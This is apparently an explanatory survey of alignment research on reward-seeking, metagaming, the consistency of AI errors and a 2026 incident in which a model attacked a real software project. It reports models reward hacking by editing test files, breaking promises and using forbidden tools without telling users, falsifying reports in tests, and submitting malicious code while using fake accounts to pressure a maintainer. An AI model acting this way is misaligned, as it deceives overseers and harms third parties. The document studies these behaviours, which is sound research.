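| Leans towards users | 40% | 70% | −30 points |
| Has a habit of writing comprehensions | 90% | 90% | 0 |

A gap of zero could occur because the model has a fixed habit, because the grader and the users influence it equally, or because it never recalls the documents while it works.

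A simple difference also understates effects near 0% or 100%, where rates have little room to change. The researchers usually compare log-odds instead, replacing each rate *R* with log(*R* / (1 − *R*)). The 30-point gap between 40% and 70% becomes about 1.25. The 8-point gap between 90% and 98% becomes about 1.69, because the odds rise from 9:1 to 49:1.

### Across the o3 run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four o3 checkpoints from the same capabilities training. They used three coding style choices: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether code should handle errors gracefully or stop immediately. Besides the grader and users, the documents described OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation, which served as a control. Testing every pair of authorities in both directions on each style choice took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint.

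Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whether the opponent was users, the leadership or EU law. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little. Training had therefore changed how the model responded to the grader in particular, not to authorities in general.

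A later checkpoint might also absorb the documents better, or reason for longer and so have more chances to remember them. The comparison between authorities doesn't fully rule this out, because better recall would enlarge an existing lean towards the grader, though it wouldn't create one. Højmark and colleagues examined these explanations separately and found that none accounted for the rise.

The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but smaller and less certain on realistic programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma. The researchers don't know why. The model may seek reward less in those settings, or it may just recall the documents less often.

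### Breaking a promise

Quotation marks matter little, so the researchers repeated the comparison with honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a leadership that demands honesty, and the other swapped the two. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, which it then needs in order to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

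| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty had come to depend much more on what it thought would earn reward. When it believed that the grader wanted honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early checkpoint did, so it had not simply become less honest. Its 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents, which suggests that it already behaved as though graders cared mainly about finished tasks.

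The choice was sometimes explicit in the model's reasoning. In one transcript, which the researchers selected as striking, the late checkpoint's reasoning included the fact that the leadership treats every broken commitment as a failure. It then turned to the grader's unit tests, which would fail if the model stopped, and the model used the forbidden tool without telling the user. In a second test, where the model suffers consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, the gap was also small early in training and large later.

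### Models with known dispositions

To check the method on models whose leanings were already known, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of the open model GPT-OSS-120B to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified the favoured authority every time. The version trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points.

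It did less well on the version that was supposed to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three sets of tasks. The original GPT-OSS-120B leaned further towards the grader, so training had moved this version towards users, but it had learned its new disposition least thoroughly of the three. All three versions learned from a fairly small set of examples, which may instil a shallower preference than a long run of reinforcement learning would.

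A more independent check used the open models GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, which Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with unit tests. Both had learned to reward hack by editing the test files. On comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in GPT-OSS-120B but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi. This matched Redwood's impression that GPT-OSS-120B was quicker to start seeking reward and reasoned about it more openly.

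The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing tests can't easily explain why GPT-OSS-120B became so responsive to a grader's preferences about Python. The previous section described researchers who rewarded cheating in the same two base models. They guessed that the models had learned a collection of tricks, because little other misconduct followed. If the models are comparable, GPT-OSS-120B may have learned something more general than tricks, though still far from broad misalignment.

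### No effect in Olmo 3

In December 2026, vigji tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developer released checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning. The grader gap was no larger in the later checkpoints, although it should have been if such training generally produces reward-seeking.

There are several possible reasons. Olmo 3 probably went through much less reinforcement learning than o3, and on a narrower range of tasks. Less variety would fit the earlier argument that varied training favours reward-seeking. Olmo 3 is also presumably much smaller than o3, and a weaker model may have a vaguer idea of what a grader is. Size can't be the whole explanation, though. Kimi K2.5 is far larger than GPT-OSS-120B, yet its gap was only 2 points before it learned to cheat. (The documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may mean little to Kimi.)

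The amount of training was at least enough to affect related behaviour. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* describes how the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute compared two 32-billion-parameter versions of the model that differed only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The later version's outputs mentioned roughly twice as often that it might be in an evaluation. This is compatible with a grader gap of zero, because a model can recognise a test without trying to please the grader.

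The document training may also have failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their recipe many times before it worked reliably. They warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the document training was poor. According to *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, models often answered direct questions about the grader correctly but then never thought of the grader while coding.

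Meinke wrote in the same month that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. The results for o3 and GPT-OSS-120B support this claim, but those for Olmo 3 and the original Kimi K2.5 don't. So far, the evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning increases the grader gap comes from one training run of one model.

### Reward as one aim among several

A large gap is good evidence that the model represents a target, because a fixed habit would not respond to information learned away from the task. As in the devaluation tests on rats, the late o3 checkpoint gets the new information outside the task. It reads about what the grader rewards and later writes code differently. The gap is weaker evidence of planning, because "recall what the grader rewards and do that" could be a short routine.

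All of these measurements come from copies trained on millions of words of fiction about graders, and the researchers never broadly compared these copies with the originals on unrelated tasks. Such training can have odd effects: when the researchers taught Kimi K2.5 that a high score on a test would lead its developers to remove its knowledge, it sometimes concluded that the developers had already removed it, and did badly because it believed it was no longer capable enough.

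A large gap doesn't mean reward is the model's only aim. The made-up model with rates of 70% and 40% might follow the grader in 30 of every 100 attempts and its ordinary habits in the other 70. The researchers also compared only the authorities they thought of. One they left out, such as the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), might influence the model more than the grader does.

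Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. In ordinary chat, the same model might rely on habits that please users, and it might reason about graders only when a task resembles its training tasks. Such a model would be a planner with several drives, including one for reward.

### Reward for its own sake

Like Meinke's toy model, the grader gap can't distinguish wanting reward for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests instead changing the model's belief about whether graders have any power over its long-term goals. A model that wants high marks for their own sake should keep pleasing a grader it believes is powerless, while one that is protecting another goal should stop. Nobody has yet reported results from this test. The paper's view is that current models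 mostly want approval for its own sake.

Readers of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* debated the same question. One thought a model with a hidden long-term goal would be unlikely to pick the wrong number so obviously, because doing so would reveal its misalignment for almost no gain. One of the researchers replied that the model might reasonably expect to reveal nothing important, since developers see small cheats all the time and seldom retrain a model heavily because of them. A model might also have started seeking reward to serve some other goal, found that it worked, and stopped thinking about the reason.

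The reply shows that the test is inconclusive, but it doesn't make a hidden goal likely. The researcher also doubted that this model was capable enough to pursue such a goal coherently over a long period.

### Metagaming

Models' written reasoning gives some idea of when they think about graders. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) describes metagaming, which is reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, as when a player in a tabletop game uses knowledge that the character lacks. Metagaming is broader than reward-seeking because a model can think about a grader and then ignore it.

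Metagaming became more common during o3's capabilities training, both in alignment tests and in hard engineering tasks. It also became more common in a task where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. A narrower kind of metagaming, reasoning that mentions the possibility of being in an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests but stayed at zero in the engineering tasks.

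Incentives also affected how often the model mentioned being evaluated. In one test, the prompt said that scoring above a certain threshold would stop the model's deployment, and these mentions increased greatly over training. They did not when the prompt said that scoring *below* the threshold would stop deployment. The two prompts use almost the same words, so the model was responding to the conflict between scoring well and being deployed.

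More reasoning about reward did not always change the model's behaviour. In a test where it could lie to a safety board, its reasoning covered a growing range of ideas about what earned reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to its starting level. Counting mentions of graders is therefore a poor substitute for changing the model's beliefs and observing its behaviour.

Later alignment training affected metagaming very differently across tests. Between the end of capabilities training and the release of o3, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of attempts in the test about falsifying reports, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming barely changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test about deployment, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Even the large fall is ambiguous, because the model may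 have learned to behave well for good reasons or merely to stop writing about graders.

Such reasoning seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled coding conversations by its staff and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies, though the models involved differed. Reasoning about graders can also occur without appearing in a model's written output. A comment on *Measuring Reward Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the forum version of the July study, quotes Anthropic's report on its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. Anthropic found internal representations of grader awareness that were less active in deployment than in the relevant training environments. Suppressing them mostly changed style and presentation, and led to no serious misconduct.

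Meinke thinks reward-seeking can still have serious effects in new situations. He attributes the July break-in by OpenAI models, mentioned earlier, to the pursuit of a high score, because training had surely never rewarded an attack on a real company. But the models were taking a security test, so they had a score to pursue. If a model were certain that nobody was scoring it, the goal "do what the grader rewards" would not favor any action, and its behavior would have to come from its other drives and habits.

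## Measurements of how consistent AI behaviour is

A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time, as the CoinRun agents did when they kept running to the right. A system whose rules conflict, or that loses track of its task, might fail differently on every attempt. To measure this difference, Hägele and colleagues gave AI models the same tasks many times and calculated how much of the error was consistent.

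### Splitting the error in two

Statisticians often divide a predictor's average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and their own average. In textbooks the variation usually comes from training the predictor again on different data, but Hägele and colleagues keep one trained model and repeat the question. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

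error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the right answer is 1. One model always answers 0.8, and another alternates between 1.0 and 0.6:

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1.0, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.5 |

The two models have the same bias, but half of the second model's error comes from its inconsistency. For a set of questions, the share of error that comes from inconsistency is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors.

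Multiple-choice answers need a different formula, because the model gives a probability to each option. The main version is

error = D(*y*, *f̄*) + average of D(*f̄*, *f*)

where *y* puts all the probability on the correct option, *f* is the model's probabilities on one attempt, *f̄* is a kind of average of *f* over all attempts, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term plays the part of bias² and the second that of variance. Two other versions gave similar results.

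In the coding tasks, each attempt either passes or fails a given test. If a model passes a test on a fraction *p* of its attempts, the error is 1 − *p*, the bias² is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The inconsistency score is the variance divided by the error, which is just *p*. A test that the model passes nine times in ten scores 0.9, and one that it always fails scores 0. Over a whole set of tests, the score can't be higher than the average pass rate, so only a model that usually passes can look very inconsistent on this measure.

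Error-incoherence still provides some information beyond the pass rate. A model that always passes one test and always fails another has an average pass rate of 0.5 and an error-incoherence of 0. A model that passes each test half the time has the same average pass rate but an error-incoherence of 0.5.

### Longer attempts

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included hard science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), software problems (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would feel about being switched off. Each model made at least 30 attempts at each question. For the science and general knowledge questions, the researchers also varied the worked examples in the prompt, using ten sets with three attempts each. They let the commercial models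 give a probability for each option, so the models could report uncertainty instead of guessing.

On every task, error-incoherence rose with the average length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Some safety questions had no fixed answer options, so the researchers converted the written answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured the spread. This spread also generally rose with longer reasoning. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

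Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain why longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors. The researchers therefore also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at that question's median amount of reasoning. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. The researchers found the same result on SWE-bench when they split attempts by the number of actions.

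This controls well for difficulty, but a critic pointed out that the questions themselves could make longer attempts vary more, whichever model was answering. A short argument may support only one or two of the options in a question, while a long one could plausibly end at any of them.

Giving models a larger reasoning budget had a different effect from letting them reason for longer by themselves. It improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget gives models more chance to go back and correct mistakes. So length alone doesn't seem to make models inconsistent, and an unusually long attempt may instead be a sign that the model was struggling.

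Even if the correlation with length is real, it isn't strong evidence against a model having a wrong goal. Suppose a wrong goal contributes a bias² of 0.04 to every task, and random errors contribute a variance of 0.01 on short tasks and 0.12 on long ones. The model's error-incoherence rises from 0.2 on short tasks to 0.75 on long ones, although the wrong goal affects both equally.

### Larger models

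The effect of model size was less regular. Hägele and colleagues sorted the general knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made more consistent errors on the easy questions, but their error-incoherence stayed level or rose on the hardest group, though the trend was noisy. Bias and variance both fell with model size in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions.

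The researchers found a similar division by question difficulty in Gemma 3 models, but Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest general knowledge questions. A critic noted that error-incoherence in Gemma 3 fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the fifth. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than size did. At a given reasoning length, Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence on the science questions, although the larger ones got more of them right.

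One of the researchers replied that error-incoherence rose clearly with intelligence or size in two of the three settings they tried. But one was a small artificial experiment, and the other was the earlier survey of people's judgements, which did not ask about repeated attempts. The evidence from the language models is mixed. It supports the claim that scale doesn't reliably make errors more consistent, but not the claim that more capable models are generally less consistent.

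The models also date from 2025 and are far less capable than the strongest current ones, so a trend across Qwen3 models of different sizes is weak evidence about systems that can work alone for much longer.

### A network trained to copy an optimiser

The artificial experiment tried to find out which a network learns first, the right target or a reliable way of reaching it. Hägele and colleagues used a smooth bowl-shaped function with four inputs,

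*f*(*x*) = ½(*x* − *b*)ᵀ*A*(*x* − *b*)

The lowest point of the bowl is at *b*, and the matrix *A* makes the sides much steeper in some directions than in others. The experiment then had three steps:

1. An ordinary program walked downhill in steps of fixed length from 20,000 random starting points, producing about 80 million examples of a position and the step that followed it.
2. Transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters learned to predict the step from the position.
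3. Each transformer made its own walks of 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points, using its own predictions throughout.

Larger transformers ended closer to the lowest point. Their bias fell much faster with size than their variance did, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the transformers learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

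That describes the result reasonably well, but the experiment is a poor model of how a system might acquire a wrong goal. Every training example led towards the same kind of target, so the transformers had no alternative target to learn, such as the corner in the cheese mazes. Critics objected that the small transformers' bias came from an inability to walk downhill, which it would be odd to call misalignment. The variance also has a different source from the variance in the language model tests. Each transformer always chose its most likely prediction, so it would take the same path every time from the same starting point, and the variance comes from differences between starting points.

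### Averaging several attempts

If inconsistent errors are random, combining attempts should cancel many of them out. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, the variance fell in proportion to the group size and the bias stayed the same. In the earlier example, where the right answer was 1, suppose the second model chose between 1.0 and 0.6 at random. Averaging four of its answers would cut the variance from 0.04 to 0.01 and the error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. The averages would still centre on 0.8, because averaging doesn't correct a consistent error.

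Averaging over many attempts is easy for exam answers but not for actions in the world, because some actions, such as deleting a database, can't be undone. Hägele and colleagues expect other kinds of error correction to have a similar effect to averaging. These would presumably include recovering from mistakes, which training on long tasks rewards.

### Whether optimisers are rare

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect inconsistent failures. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule. A language model is one because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Dynamical systems that optimise one fixed objective have "measure zero", meaning that a system chosen at random would almost certainly not be one of them. In a version for a wider audience, they add that the number of constraints needed to make a system progress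 steadily towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in its state. More capable models can be in more states and take more actions, so making them pursue a goal consistently may not get easier as they improve.

Critics replied that systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet language models do both. Training doesn't pick a system at random, which is the objection Belrose and Pope made to counting possible goals, and it seems just as strong here. The critics added that developers are working hard to build systems that complete long, difficult tasks.

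One of the researchers accepted the comparison and said the point was that developers have to work hard for almost every interesting property, including this one. The researcher added that developers' current efforts reduce the total error but do not target the balance between bias and variance. Better models will act more like optimisers of what they were trained to do, and the open question is what their remaining failures will look like.

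The argument from rarity shows that consistent pursuit of a goal won't appear by accident, but few people in the dispute thought it would. We can't use the argument to determine whether training produces that consistency before or after it produces the right goal, because the right goal is just as rare among the possibilities.

### What the ratio leaves out

The critics' main complaint is that error-incoherence is a ratio. A model that alternates between 0.99 and 1.01 when the right answer is 1 has no bias and a mean squared error of only 0.0001, but it gets the highest possible score, 1. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything scores 0. A model can therefore score high while performing almost perfectly, and it might be extremely good at pursuing a goal.

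The researcher replied that a model whose few errors are mostly variance would still be much better than one whose errors are mostly bias. If it pursued a goal it was not trained for, that goal would differ between copies of the model and change over time. A participant in the debate argued more fully that a highly capable system with a wrong goal would usually identify the best way to pursue it and have no reason to act at random, so its failures should resemble each other. Inconsistent failures would therefore be some evidence that the system is confused rather than competently pursuing the wrong goal. The participant considered the study extremely weak evidence on this point, but still worth having.

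The argument assumes that having the wrong goal would affect the answers the researchers measured. A model could have a firm goal of its own and no reason to answer a chemistry question wrongly. Its mistakes in chemistry would then come from gaps in its knowledge, and how much they varied would be little evidence about its goal. The researcher said that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not want. This holds only if the schemer acts on its goal during the test, and a schemer performs well in tests so that it can act on its goal later.

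Random choices can also be part of a good strategy. The best way to play rock-paper-scissors against a skilled opponent is to choose at random, so a player who is always trying to win will still act differently in identical situations. Hägele and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by using tasks with one right answer, but this excludes open-ended tasks, where a model would have the most opportunity to show a goal of its own.

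Much of the dispute came from the word "coherence". People use it for at least three properties:

- getting a similar result when the same task is repeated
- avoiding contradictions within one attempt
- keeping one objective over time and working towards it

The study measures only the first, and only for errors. The third matters most for determining whether a system has a constant goal. Repeated attempts could produce different results because the model changed its objective, or because it pursued the same objective each time but made different mistakes.

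After the criticism, the researchers renamed the measure from "incoherence" to "error-incoherence". They also revised the text to clarify that it is separate from the total error and from how consistent a model is when it succeeds. One of them agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligent systems. Another apologised for sloppy passages in the popular version but stood by the paper.

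In the revised paper, Hägele and colleagues still predict that AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

They make an important exception for goals that developers reward by mistake. Their paper splits the bias into two parts:

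bias = bias from missing the training objective + bias from a badly chosen training objective

They expect the variance and the first part of the bias to shrink towards zero once models are capable enough. The second part would remain, because getting better at optimising a bad objective doesn't bring a model closer to what the developers wanted. They believe the objectives in their own tasks were well chosen, so the study leaves out the kind of bias that worries them most. It is also the kind that matters for reward-seeking, since a model that is good at pleasing its grader can do so consistently.

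### Fitting preferences to a utility function

Another way to measure consistency is to ask a model what it prefers. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had language models choose between pairs of described outcomes and looked for a utility function that accounted for their choices. Larger models' choices fitted a utility function better. The hot mess theory would suggest the opposite trend, but the two measurements concern different things, since a model can rank outcomes consistently and still give varying answers to hard science questions.

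Circular or random choices would fit badly, as in Brown and Young's test on agents in mazes, so a good fit is evidence that the model's answers reflect something stable.

Critics objected that a small change in the wording or order of the options can change a model's choice. For example, if a model always picks the first option, and researchers ask every question in both orders and average the results, each outcome wins exactly half the time. The model then looks indifferent between all outcomes, even though it is only following a rule about position. If larger models rely less on position, their choices will fit a utility function better for that reason alone. Researchers can guard against this by checking how often choices stay the same when the order or wording changes, before they fit a utility function to them.

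A question that makes the model pick one of two options also can't reveal the preferential gaps that Thornley described. Someone with no preference between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album still has to name one of them. The data may then fit a complete ranking partly because the model had no way to report that it lacked a preference.

As with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, even a perfect fit would not show that a model has a simple goal or that it plans. A model could answer consistently by repeating widely shared opinions from its training data, such as that saving two lives is better than saving one. The ranking would count as a goal model only if it controlled what the model does during tasks where nobody asks for its opinion.

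### Condemning an attack and carrying it out

A security incident in July 2026, separate from the break-in by OpenAI models, led to a direct comparison between what models say about an action and whether they take it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise when the model attacked a real, unrelated software project. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had treated the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise.

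Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating this. From each edited summary, they let the model continue its task and separately asked it about the situation. When the model continued the task, a simulator with no internet access supplied the results of its actions.

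After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in all 25 attempts even with 16 additions. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued the attack. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their behaviour depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, a clear gap remained in three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

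Forgetting can't easily explain these results. One suggestion in the debate over error-incoherence was that models often fail on long tasks because they lose track of something they read much earlier, and that repeating it just before the decision would correct them. Here the model had just resumed work from a summary that contained the information, and it could use that information to answer a question.

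Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attempts that continued the attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 also gave bad arguments that he or she was simulated, and did so more often than any other model tested. In 90% of its answers, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as evidence that the whole environment was artificial. The researchers listed 15 types of invalid argument, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Claude models made fewer such arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete assigned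 tasks.

They also ran a broader test with 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a specified target. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it held back:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
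| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The low rates in newer Claude models may not reflect better motives, because those models mentioned that they might be in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because its reasoning usually included the claim that the results of its actions were fabricated. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for its reasoning and might have attacked more in a longer test.

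These figures also show that, because error-incoherence is a ratio, a model that attacks far less often could look far more incoherent. If the right outcome is never to deliver the code, Mythos 5 counts as passing 40% of the time, so its error-incoherence can't be above 0.4. GPT-5.6 Sol passes 93% of the time and could score as high as 0.93.

On the simple-goal view, Mythos 5 was only trying to complete its task. That would explain why it persisted through 16 corrections, planned around obstacles and mostly gave practical reasons when it stopped. It could state that the attack was harmful, but it would not have used that knowledge in its decisions. The main difficulty for this view is that an explicit instruction not to attack stopped the model in 22 of 25 attempts. A model that aimed to complete the task at any cost should have attacked anyway, though one that aimed to complete it *as instructed*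 might have stopped.

On the heuristics picture, the gap arises because developers train models separately to answer questions about harm well and to finish long technical tasks. Each kind of training could leave its own habits, with nothing to make the model apply the first set while it is using the second. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have generalised less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the training information needed to test this.

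A drive to please the grader would also fit these results. A grader would probably reward the model for condemning the attack in a conversation about ethics and for reaching the target in a hacking exercise. One short rule would then produce both the judgement and the action, which would seem inconsistent only because the grader rewards different things in the two settings. The experiment did not vary what the model believed about its grader, so it can't separate this explanation from the others.

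The bad arguments count against a *clean* goal-directed system in Carlsmith's sense, in which wanting to finish a task should not affect beliefs about who is real. The researchers asked Mythos 5 after every turn whether the maintainer was real. As the attack went on, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. Either its beliefs or its answers were shifting to suit what it was doing. In both cases the model was planning competently towards an outcome, but its aim and its beliefs about the situation were not stored separately.
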